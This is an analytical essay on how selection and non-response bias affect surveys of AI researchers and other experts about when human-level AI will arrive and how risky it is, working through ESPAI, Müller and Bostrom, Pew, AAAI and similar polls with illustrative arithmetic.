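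Three replies can show little more than that some people with early dates had also ignored the first invitation, so scepticism was not the only reason for silence. If three-quarters of TOP100's non-respondents expected HLMI later than the group's median, two of them drawn at random would still both give earlier dates one time in sixteen. The three were not a random draw either, because 25 of the 28 refused again or stayed silent. Someone who answers a second request probably objects to the questionnaire less than Dreyfus did, so the follow-up was least likely to get answers from the people it was meant to find. It also left out EETN, the group with the lowest response rate, because Müller and Bostrom had contacted its members through a mailing list and could not tell who had replied.

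### A second comparison, in 2018

Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly selected attendees at three events in the summer of 2018. Two were mainstream conferences held together in Stockholm, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The third, in Prague, was a joint conference on human-level AI (HLAI), which included that year's AGI conference. The researchers collected 286 email addresses in Stockholm and received 119 complete responses (42%). In Prague, they collected 120 addresses and received 45 complete responses (38%). The completion rates printed in the paper, 37.5% and 50.6%, do not match these counts. The 42% and 38% figures cover only people who had agreed to receive the survey, so the rates among everyone approached were lower if anyone refused in person.

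Respondents estimated how many years it would take before AI could do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human. The questions did not use the term AGI. Some let a collection of separate systems share the work, while others required a single broadly capable system. Across all respondents, the median estimate of the time until a 50% chance of reaching each level was 10 years for half of the tasks, 25 years for 90% of them with separate systems, and 50 years for 99%, whether with separate systems or a single one.

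A regression then compared attendees while holding job type, region of residence and gender constant. It used the logarithm of each person's forecast, so its results translate into ratios. If these are natural logarithms, HLAI attendees expected a single system capable of 99% of human tasks in a little under half the time that comparable attendees in Stockholm did, so a wait of 50 years would become about 23. The ratio was about one half for 90% of tasks and about two-thirds for 50% of tasks, though the difference at 50% could be due to chance (p = 0.06). In the abstract of the 2020 journal version, Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise report that the conferences gave similar forecasts for the current decade and diverged on the extreme scenarios.

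The Prague attendees seem to differ from others specifically in thinking that the hardest steps towards human-level AI are less difficult. General optimism about technology fits this pattern less well, because it should shorten every forecast, including those for the next few years. Conference attendance, job, region and gender together accounted for between 6% and 16% of the variation in the forecasts, depending on the scenario, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

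### Do optimists enter the field?

These gaps fit AI Impacts' argument that optimists are more likely to go into AI research, and especially into AGI. A made-up example shows how this could bias a whole group without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose equally well-informed students guess dates for human-level AI spread evenly between 2030 and 2090, with an average of 2060. Those who guess a date before 2050 go into AGI research, and the rest do something else. The AGI researchers' average is then 2040, which is 20 years too early compared with the full group's, and everyone else's is 2070, which is 10 years too late. The smaller group is further off, as AI Impacts expects in the real case.

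Sorting people like this biases the published record, though not an average of everyone's views, if the optimistic groups make more than their share of predictions. AI Impacts thinks they do. About 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

The estimate that AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by about two decades is based on little evidence. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a collection of public statements that includes 13 from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. The median predicted dates were 2033 and 2051, a gap of 18 years. AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made their statements earlier. If they had, that would explain some of the gap, because two people who both say "in 25 years" a decade apart give dates ten years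 apart. The estimate also compares only the middle of each group. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap ranges from about five years between the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty between the least optimistic.

People who volunteer a prediction in public may also differ from those who answer a questionnaire. AI Impacts found that surveys tend to give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Müller and Bostrom's ten-year gap between AGI conference attendees and leading authors comes from a survey, so it is the better guide to how far the two groups differ, although it too compares only 72 attendees with 29 authors.

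The gap is a rough upper limit on the bias only if the other explanations would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier, and AI Impacts concedes that expertise could make them earlier or later. If knowing the problem well makes researchers more cautious, the gap understates the bias. For example, a 30-year bias towards early dates, offset by ten years of well-founded caution, would look like a 20-year gap. If researchers instead see that the problem is easier than outsiders think, the bias could be zero.

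The gap therefore isn't enough to show bias, because selection and expertise could each explain even its details, and none of these surveys collected the evidence needed to tell them apart. For example, 46% of Müller and Bostrom's AGI respondents named whole brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a brain) among the approaches likely to contribute most to HLMI, while nobody in TOP100 did. The AGI researchers may have studied a route that the others had overlooked, or they may have entered the field already attached to it. Working in a field can also make people more optimistic through wishful thinking, which is a third possible explanation.

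A better test would survey students before they chose a specialism and again some years later, asking each time when they expect AGI. If future AGI researchers already gave earlier dates than the others in the first survey, selection would explain that part of the gap. Any later growth in the gap would have to come from what happened afterwards, whether learning or wishful thinking.

### From the field to the conference hall

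People who attend AGI conferences are a selected group even within their field. The main reason is probably the topic, since a researcher who thinks AGI is a confused idea has little reason to spend a week at a conference devoted to it. Cost also matters, because someone whose employer sees AGI as a serious goal may travel at the employer's expense, while a researcher who works elsewhere would have to pay for the trip or take leave. Neither Müller and Bostrom nor Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked who had paid for the trip.

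People who live near a conference can attend more cheaply, so its location would affect the results if opinions varied by region. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found weak evidence that they do. Residents of Europe and North America expected a wait for separate systems that do 99% of human tasks about half as long as that expected by a mixed group from Africa, South America, Oceania and unidentified places. However, only two of the fifteen regional comparisons for these dates were statistically significant, and one such result would be unsurprising by chance.

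Among conference attendees, interest in the questionnaire affects who responds. The PT-AI list included about 15 people who came for a workshop on the web and philosophy, and Müller and Bostrom noticed that a number of the non-respondents were from that workshop. At the AGI conferences, they announced the poll in person and sent it about ten days later, which may help explain why the response rate there was the highest of the four groups polled.

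The effects of these steps multiply. Suppose people who expect AGI soon are 1.5 times as likely as others to go into AGI research. Suppose they are also 1.5 times as likely as other AGI researchers to attend a given conference, and 1.5 times as likely as other attendees to reply to the survey. They would then be about 3.4 times as likely as others to end up in the results, even though no single step has a strong effect. A survey that draws its names from published papers avoids some of this, because it can include co-authors who didn't attend the conference.

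## Who answers the large surveys of AI authors?

Several large surveys of AI researchers draw their samples from the author lists of leading conferences and journals. ESPAI is the longest-running of them, and its newest round, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 under a title that summarizes the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

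At least one of their forecasts already looks far too late. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent thought AI would not solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd says the survey covered over 1,000 researchers, but far fewer probably answered this question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked each respondent to forecast dates for only four of 39 tasks. If it did the same in 2024, the 2054 median comes from about 160 people.

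AI Impacts calls the 2024 round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents. The response rate probably fell. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in the AI Impacts *FAQ* that tens of thousands of invitees did not take part in 2024. If there were 20,000, about 7% of those invited replied, half the 2023 rate.

The response rate fell with each round. The last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance.

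| Round | Publication venues | Replies | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Opinions on the long-run outcome changed much less than the predicted dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in 2016 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that HLMI would be extremely good for humanity and a 5% chance that it would be extremely bad, for example by causing human extinction. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% again in 2022 and 2023.

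### From 21,800 names to 2,778 replies

The 2023 round is the best documented. AI Impacts took about 21,800 names from six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. About 15% of the people at those working addresses answered at least one question, and 14% finished the survey.

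The invitation went out in October 2023, after what Grace and colleagues call an eventful year. In that year, OpenAI launched ChatGPT and thousands of people signed two public letters on AI safety. The invitation did not mention risk, but some recipients may have thought of those letters when they saw a survey on the future of AI.

AI Impacts announced the survey in advance, offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work after testing that reward in a pilot, and sent repeated reminders. In 2022, the reminders roughly doubled the response rate, from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17% after several more emails. Because $50 is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer at an AI company, the reward could raise the response rate but also tilt the sample towards junior researchers.

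To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Each of the 39 tasks got around 250 estimates in 2023, and only about a quarter of respondents saw the extinction question with a 100-year limit. An average of 96% of those who saw a standard question answered it, and 90% answered the most-skipped one, though some readers thought the small numbers meant that most people had refused to answer. Random assignment makes each result less precise but doesn't favour any opinion.

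### What the checks on non-response can detect

AI Impacts used public information to compare people who answered its 2023 survey with many who did not. Most groups responded at similar rates, but women responded at about 66% of the overall rate, and people who did their undergraduate degree in Asia at 84% of it. Women expected somewhat less extreme outcomes, whether good or bad, so having too few of them makes the results slightly too extreme. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI somewhat earlier and gave higher median risks, so a balanced sample would have given earlier dates for HLMI and higher estimates of risk.

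Neither imbalance can have changed the results much. Women made up about 10% of the researchers on the list and responded at 66% of the usual rate, so they would make up about 6.6% of the replies. Even if their average risk estimate were ten points below men's, raising their share of the replies to 10% would lower the overall mean by only about a third of a point.

This check can detect bias only if the bias is linked to a trait that AI Impacts could look up. Suppose 18% of men and 18% of women in the field put the risk at 10% or more, and these people are three times as likely to reply as their colleagues. Men and women would then respond at the same rate and the sample would look balanced, even though about 40% of the replies would come from the 18% who put the risk that high.

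The completion rate tests whether people leave when they reach questions they dislike. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the 5% who left were the least worried people and another 5%, the least worried of those remaining, skipped the final extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

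Grace also argues that if many researchers had refused the survey because they expected questions about extinction, many others would have quit when they reached those questions. This is reasonable, but people who have started have a reason to finish, since they have already spent time on the survey and want the $50. People with strong objections may also never have started.

About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, or roughly 490 people in 2023. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 49%, just enough to pull the median below 5%. This is unlikely, since only the third page mentions extinction and people close surveys for many ordinary reasons, but AI Impacts doesn't know why they left.

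Another check is whether people took the survey because they were already worried about AI. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend fifteen minutes on a survey because of it, so this is good evidence that AI safety enthusiasts did not create the 5% median.

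This comparison is weaker evidence about missing sceptics, because a researcher who had thought hard about AI risk, found it absurd and deleted the invitation would not belong to the group that had thought little about it, even if they had replied. Respondents also favour round numbers, so two groups can share a median of 5% while differing a good deal in how many people give 10% or more. Comparing those shares would be more sensitive than comparing medians.

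AI Impacts has also tested whether its reputation affects who replies. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. The response rate barely changed, though Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Even a steady rate would not rule out bias, because a logo that attracted fifty worried researchers and put off fifty sceptics would shift the average answer without changing the number of replies. To detect that, AI Impacts would need to compare the answers given under each logo.

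The consistency of the results over time has a similar weakness. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, although in 2016 almost nobody had heard of AI Impacts and a larger share of those invited replied. The median might have risen if recognition of the organisers had since brought in many worried people, but a moderate change in who replied could have left it at 5%. A bias already present in 2016 would not show up in the comparison.

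These checks use either the answers of people who took part or public facts about people who did not, so none of them measures the opinions of researchers who never opened the survey. To get closer to those opinions, Grace suggests offering a group of people much more than $50. If AI Impacts chose that group at random and far more of them replied, any difference between their answers and everyone else's would give an estimate of what the less willing researchers think. People who refuse on principle might still turn down the money.

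### A 2019 survey by another team

Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, which gives some idea of whether the response pattern is peculiar to AI Impacts. Respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each) and more often worked at universities. Surveys of this kind may therefore under-represent senior researchers and company staff, who are most likely to direct large AI projects. This would affect the results only if their views differ from those of their junior and academic colleagues.

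*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority. Selection would have to be fairly strong to create that majority, with people who wanted more emphasis on safety replying a little over twice as readily as everyone else. A ratio of 1.4 would be enough to create the majority of 2023 ESPAI respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

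In the 2016 ESPAI, 47% of respondents wanted safety to have a higher priority, and by 2019 the figure had risen to 68%. If opinion in the field had not changed, the willingness of safety-minded researchers to reply, relative to other researchers, would have to have grown about 2.4-fold in those three years. A real change of opinion is more plausible, especially since the two response rates were probably similar.

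The result is weaker evidence of fear of catastrophe than it may seem, because Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as work on making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend. An engineer who wants more reliable software could support that work and still think extinction far-fetched.

### The dispute in Scientific American

The best-known criticisms of the 2023 ESPAI, published in Scientific American, came from Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part, and Margaret Mitchell, who ignored the invitation. Grace's *FAQ* answers most of their points without naming them.

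Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out conferences on AI ethics. Grace defends the choice of venues as a transparent rule, because AI Impacts wrote to every author it could contact at a set of top venues and did not decide for itself who counted as an expert. The rule avoids hand-picking authors, but someone still had to choose the venues. Grace and colleagues found that adding four venues in 2023 hardly changed the answers, but none of the four specialises in ethics, so the finding is only mildly reassuring.

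This omission can have only a limited effect on the results because it left out relatively few people. Suppose the ethics conferences would have added 1,000 names to the list of 21,800, replying at the usual rate, and none of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The share of respondents giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to about 36%. Mitchell's objection is stronger as a point about who deserves to be heard on the risks of AI, because a small field will always have little influence on a survey that counts every author equally.

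Dietterich objected that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace replied that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction, and that the other question about extinction came at the end. But a survey's perspective also depends on what it asks. The 2016 version included an excerpt from an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous, and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. It also asked whether an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, was likely. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 questions as nearly identical to the earlier ones. A sceptic could reasonably see a particular school of thought behind them, even though respondents were free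 to disagree.

The results depend more on how many others refused for reasons like Dietterich's than on whether he was right. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who did not want to take the survey a link where they could briefly explain why, and twelve did. Two of them said that, among other motives, they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research. One expected advocacy for slowing AI down, and the other thought a focus on long-term risks would draw attention away from "systemic problems".

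If two in twelve, or one-sixth, of all non-respondents refused for such reasons and would have put the risk below 10%, while the rest resembled the respondents, then 40% of respondents giving at least 10% would correspond to about 34% of everyone invited. With only twelve answers, the 95% range for that one-sixth runs from about 2% to 48%, and at 48% the share of everyone invited would be about 24%. This range also treats the twelve as a random sample of non-respondents, which they were not, because someone with a grievance has more reason to follow the link than someone who is merely busy.

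Grace also points out that "don't have time" is hard to interpret, because the same person might have found the time if the subject had worried them more. This applies to Mitchell, who generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. Her reason had nothing to do with extinction, but a colleague with the same rule might have made an exception if they were afraid of extinction.

Selection can also work in the other direction. Grace reports that a few people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations.

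Grace answers critics who think a 15% response rate is too low by comparing it with the rates of other surveys. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of only about 10% for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people. A more recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. These figures show that AI Impacts got a good response rate for a large email survey, but not that its results are unbiased, because the other surveys may be biased too.

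Grace also responds to the suspicion that AI Impacts might shape its results to please its funders. Grace says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that AI Impacts raised much of it specifically to pay respondents, which should make the sample less biased. This is a fair reply to the charge of deliberate distortion, but it has no bearing on whether the people who accepted the payment resemble those who didn't.

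### Wording can move the dates further

Eliminating selection bias would not have removed the gap between the 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, 2047) and full automation of labor (FAOL, 2116), since both came from the same pool of researchers. That gap is 69 years, about seven times the one Müller and Bostrom found between AGI conference attendees and the most cited AI authors.

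Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. To calculate both years, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year at which the average reached 50%. Neither year is therefore the median of people's answers. They used the same method for both questions, so it does not explain why the answers differ.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list differences between the questions that could matter. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may have made it harder for them to imagine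 machines doing every job.

As a third method, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance during their time in it, and projected that pace forwards. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. The projection doesn't show which forecast is better, because it ignores any acceleration and covers one area at a time. But a newspaper could have reported any of the three numbers as what AI researchers expect, since all three came from the same group of respondents.

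Changes between rounds are less sensitive to wording, though not reliably so. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait fell by about a third on both questions, from 37 to 24 years for HLMI and from 142 to 93 for FAOL, so a quirk of one question is unlikely to have caused the shift. From 2016 to 2022, however, the expected date moved one year earlier for HLMI and 28 years later for FAOL, so the change on one question was a poor guide to the change on the other.

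Risk estimates depend less than dates do on which of the ESPAI questions people answered. The three 2023 questions on extinction or disempowerment had medians of 5% or 10%. The mean was 16.2% among AI authors and 50.5% in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled with a nearly identical question. Even allowing for the later date and the changes to the question, the difference in who answered probably explains much of that gap. A reader of these surveys should therefore look first at who answered when interpreting risk estimates, although for dates the exact question is the first thing to check.

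One exception is an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, discussed in the AI Impacts *FAQ*. One group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. If AI researchers responded similarly, the wording would matter far more than any plausible selection effect.

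Grace doubts that people who think the risk is tiny would answer 5%. Someone who put it at one in a million but felt obliged to type a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as poor approximations of a tiny number. And people who have thought a lot about the subject, and so have had more chances to compare the risk with other rare events, give similar or somewhat higher estimates than the rest. This last point is open to selection effects, though, because people who thought a lot and concluded that the risk was negligible may not have replied.

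Respondents also differ in which outcomes they have in mind when they give a number. The ESPAI questions combine human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents wrote in comments that they were thinking of outcomes other than extinction. Grace accepts that reporting the answers simply as a risk of extinction can mislead.

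## Do answers change with the field, employer or country of those asked?

AI Impacts draws its respondents from the author lists of a few AI venues. Other organisers have surveyed members of a scientific society, computer science professors, specialists in language or robotics, national security officials, and people who work on AI safety. Their headline percentages range from 3% to 78%, mostly because they asked different questions. When groups answered the same question about dates, answers varied far more with the region where researchers took their first degree than with whether they worked on AI or robotics.

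### The surveys and their questions

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 members as part of a presidential panel on the future of AI research. A month later the Pew Research Center compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 US adults. Pew found its experts among the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and kept only those who lived in the United States. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London received 4,260 replies at a 4% response rate, so they must have invited roughly 100,000 people. In another 2025 survey, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with ideas from AI safety, to find out why experts disagree about existential risk.

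Two surveys from 2026 reached people outside AI research. One was a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. Panellists in a Delphi study typically rate the same items more than once and see the group's answers in between. The 272 panellists came from the AI industry, academia, government and the community, according to the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) gives the views of national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals.

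The older surveys mostly cover narrower groups. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh compared AI researchers, roboticists and readers of The Conversation, a news site. Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, in 2022. The polling firm Generation Lab surveyed computer science professors in 2023. Two surveys published in 2021 covered people who work on AI's long-term risks, one by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the other by Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett.

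| Survey | Frame | Replies (response rate, if known) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Members of the society | 475 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
| Pew, 2025 | Authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, US residents | 1,013 | How will AI affect the US over 20 years? | 56% positive |
| O'Donovan, 2025 | AI researchers in over 90 countries | 4,260 (4%) | What worries you most about AI? (free text) | 3% named existential risk |
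| Field, 2025 | AI experts | 111 | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 78% agreed |
| University of Queensland and MIT, 2026 | Experts on AI risk from several sectors | 272 | How serious is each risk, in two scenarios? | Severe threat to national security, finance and IT |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | National security professionals | 111 | Is the risk of an AI catastrophe tolerable for the sake of AI leadership? | Majority at or above their tolerance |
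| Walsh, 2017 | AI authors / roboticists / news readers | 200 / 101 / 548 | When is there a 50% chance of machines doing most professions as well as a typical person? | 2061 / 2065 / 2039 |
| Michael, 2022 | Researchers with at least two recent NLP papers | 327 of 6,323 (5%) | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century? | 36% agreed |
| Generation Lab, 2023 | Professors at leading US computer science departments | 213 | Will AI stay under human control? | About one in five said "definitely" |
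| Bensinger, 2021 | Staff of organisations working on long-term AI risk | 44 of 117 (38%) | How likely is a drastically worse future because AI does not do what its deployers intend? | Median 30%, mean 40% |
| Carlier, 2021 | AI safety and governance researchers | 75 of 135 (56%) | If AI causes an existential catastrophe, how? | No scenario dominated |

### Which results can be compared?

Most pairs of rows cannot be compared because the surveys asked different questions. In Field's survey, 78% agreed that colleagues ought to be concerned, which a person can believe while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Michael's respondents judged whether a catastrophe was plausible, and one researcher may call a 1% chance plausible while another may require 20%. The news summary Improve the News' *Survey* reported this result under a headline that 36% of researchers "fear" a nuclear-level catastrophe,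 although the respondents were NLP specialists and had been asked only whether one was plausible.

In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 3% of researchers named extinction as their greatest worry, whereas about 40% of respondents to the 2023 ESPAI gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. The different question formats explain much more of this gap than selection does. Even if the researchers most worried about extinction had replied only a third as readily as everyone else, their true share would be about 8%. O'Donovan's team asked only for people's greatest worry. Responsible AI UK presents this as a strength, since the aim was to learn how researchers see the risks now, not to use them as forecasters. That aim is sensible, but with this format we can infer little from the 3% about what probabilities the same people would have given.

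Walsh's survey allows a cleaner comparison between fields, since all three groups answered the same question. Roboticists and other AI researchers gave similar dates, though the roboticists' experience of machines failing at physical tasks might have led them to give much later ones. The roboticists' median for a 50% chance was four years later, and their median for a 10% chance was two years earlier (2033 against 2035). The news readers expected the same milestone more than two decades before either group of specialists. These readers had volunteered to answer questions after choosing to read an article on the subject, so the gap can't be attributed to their lack of expertise alone.

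Walsh also defined the milestone much as Müller and Bostrom had. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey gave a median of 2050, and the AI authors Walsh surveyed in 2017 gave 2061. The later date is slightly surprising, because a computer had beaten a champion at the board game Go in the four years between. But only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied, so chance could easily account for the difference.

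When Pew asked experts and the public the same questions, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Even if optimistic experts had replied twice as readily as the others, the true figure among the experts invited would be about 39%, more than double the public's. So some of the gap is almost certainly a real difference between people who present papers at AI conferences and people who don't. It could come from knowledge of AI, from the sort of person who goes into the field, or from having a career that depends on it.

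### Do most researchers want to slow down?

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The article's published summary gives neither the sampling frame nor the response rate, and readers would need both before treating this as the view of the profession. A 55% majority, for example, could come from an evenly split group if supporters of a slowdown were about 1.2 times as likely to reply as opponents.

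Earlier surveys found less support for slowing or halting AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, about 38% a faster one, and the rest the current speed. In the AAAI survey, 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to fully control such systems.

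The AAAI result conflicts with the new one less than it seems. The answer "slowing or stopping" covers two policies, so people who want a modest slowdown can choose it even if they reject a halt. The AAAI question also set a very demanding condition, since full control might never be possible. The 2023 ESPAI question is closer to the new one, although a rate of progress that makes someone optimistic is not quite the same as a policy they would support. If opinion had not changed since then, a rise from 35% to just over half would require supporters of slowing to have become nearly twice as likely to reply, relative to their colleagues. A different organiser and framing could produce that shift. But a real change of opinion over three years of rapid progress is at least as plausible, and only repeating the old question with its old framing could distinguish the two explanations.

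### What national security officials were asked

The two 2026 surveys in the table asked whether the risk was acceptable, so their results are hard to compare with probability estimates. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the Delphi study put catastrophic risks from AI far above standard thresholds of tolerability. Engineers who set such thresholds for dams or nuclear plants usually choose very low probabilities when many people could die, so a panel could put AI far above them without thinking a catastrophe likely. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the website of Soares's book, similarly argues that even a 5% chance of killing everyone should cause extreme alarm. The median AI author and the Delphi panel may therefore agree more than the headline results suggest.

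The Institute for Security and Technology wanted to find out what national security practitioners believe, as opposed to researchers or the public. But it reports that 93% of its respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, which is surely far above the proportion among all officers and diplomats. Nearly half had experience in the Department of Defense and 36% in the State Department. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the work. If invitees knew this, some may have accepted or declined because of it.

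Similar caution applies to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey of 350 foreign policy experts. More than 80% expected AI governance to be fragmented, and CFR reports that only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI. These are judgements about governments, which diplomats probably understand better than computer scientists do. They are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe, though someone who expects governments to fail has a reason to put that chance higher.

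### Country

In all three rounds of ESPAI from 2016 to 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In 2016, the Asian group's forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 30 years, and the North American group's after 74. That 44-year difference is more than four times the gap between AGI conference attendees and the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

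Expertise doesn't easily explain why forecasts differed between countries. Everyone in the 2016 survey had recently published at one of the same two conferences, so reviewers had held them to the same standard. If technical knowledge determined their forecasts, groups selected this way should have given broadly similar dates. Something else must explain the difference, such as attitudes to technology or different readings of an English questionnaire, but we can't tell which from the survey. Whatever the cause, the mix of countries in a sample can change its forecast dates substantially.

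This matters for surveys that cover only one country. Pew interviewed US residents, and Generation Lab polled professors at US universities. Both probably included many people who took their first degrees in Asia, because American departments and companies hire from all over the world, so leaving out other countries likely has a smaller effect than the 44-year gap suggests. But a researcher who moved from Beijing to Boston may differ from one who stayed, and a US-only survey misses those who stayed. The AI Impacts frame includes authors in China who publish at international conferences, but misses those whose work appears only in Chinese journals or company reports.

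### Gender and seniority

Among Pew's experts, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, so about a quarter of the respondents must have been women. A panel with equal numbers of men and women would have given about 50%, still nearly three times the public's figure.

Women surveyed by Michael and colleagues were also more concerned about catastrophe. About 46% of them thought an AI catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war plausible, ten points more than respondents overall. In ESPAI, however, women expected somewhat less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Perhaps women in AI are more doubtful about its effects on society but no more inclined to expect the worst. Correcting a sample for gender could therefore increase the concern measured by one question and leave the result of another unchanged.

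Seniority seems to matter less, at least for dates. In the 2016 ESPAI, citation counts and career stage did not predict when people expected HLMI. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, respondents from the Greek AI association and from the 100 most cited authors gave the same median date and similar risk estimates. Only 55 people in those two groups answered, so the survey could have missed a moderate difference. Still, including too many doctoral students probably biases the results less than including too few countries.

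### Employer, and the missing laboratory staff

University and company researchers disagree most visibly about companies. In Pew's survey, about 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether companies should be free to train AI on any publicly available data. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 25% of people in the AI industry thought so, compared with 20% of the UK public, while academics were even more likely than the public to want explicit permission from the creator. Self-interest is an obvious possible explanation for both differences, and it can influence professors too, since they compete with these companies for staff and attention.

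In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about the future of AI, at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. A sample of 25 chosen by the interviewers can't show how common either view is, but the direction of the split is informative because company researchers are the most likely to have seen AI doing AI research.

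Field's interviews and Pew's survey both suggest that staff at the leading laboratories are the most impressed by AI and the general public the least. This also conflicts with the view of O'Donovan and colleagues, who wrote that their results support the idea that "distance lends enchantment", a phrase from the sociology of science for the way a technology impresses people who don't see the messy work behind it. The idea may hold for executives and commentators, whom O'Donovan's team partly had in mind, but it doesn't describe laboratory staff or the general public.

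Surveys that find respondents through their publications reach few of the people at the centre of this disagreement. Companies have become less willing to publish work that competitors could use, and they post much of what they do release on their own websites. An engineer can therefore train the largest models for years without becoming eligible for such a survey. Company employees who are eligible are more likely to work on topics their employer is happy to discuss in public.

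Suppose the 2023 list of about 21,800 names had left out 3,000 laboratory researchers who would have replied at the usual rate. If all of them had given an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance, including them would have raised the share of respondents at that level from 38% to about 45%. If 60% of them had, the share would have risen to about 40%. Their absence matters more for questions on which they have private information, such as how capable next year's models will be, because answers from a few hundred informed people may be more useful than answers from thousands of outsiders.

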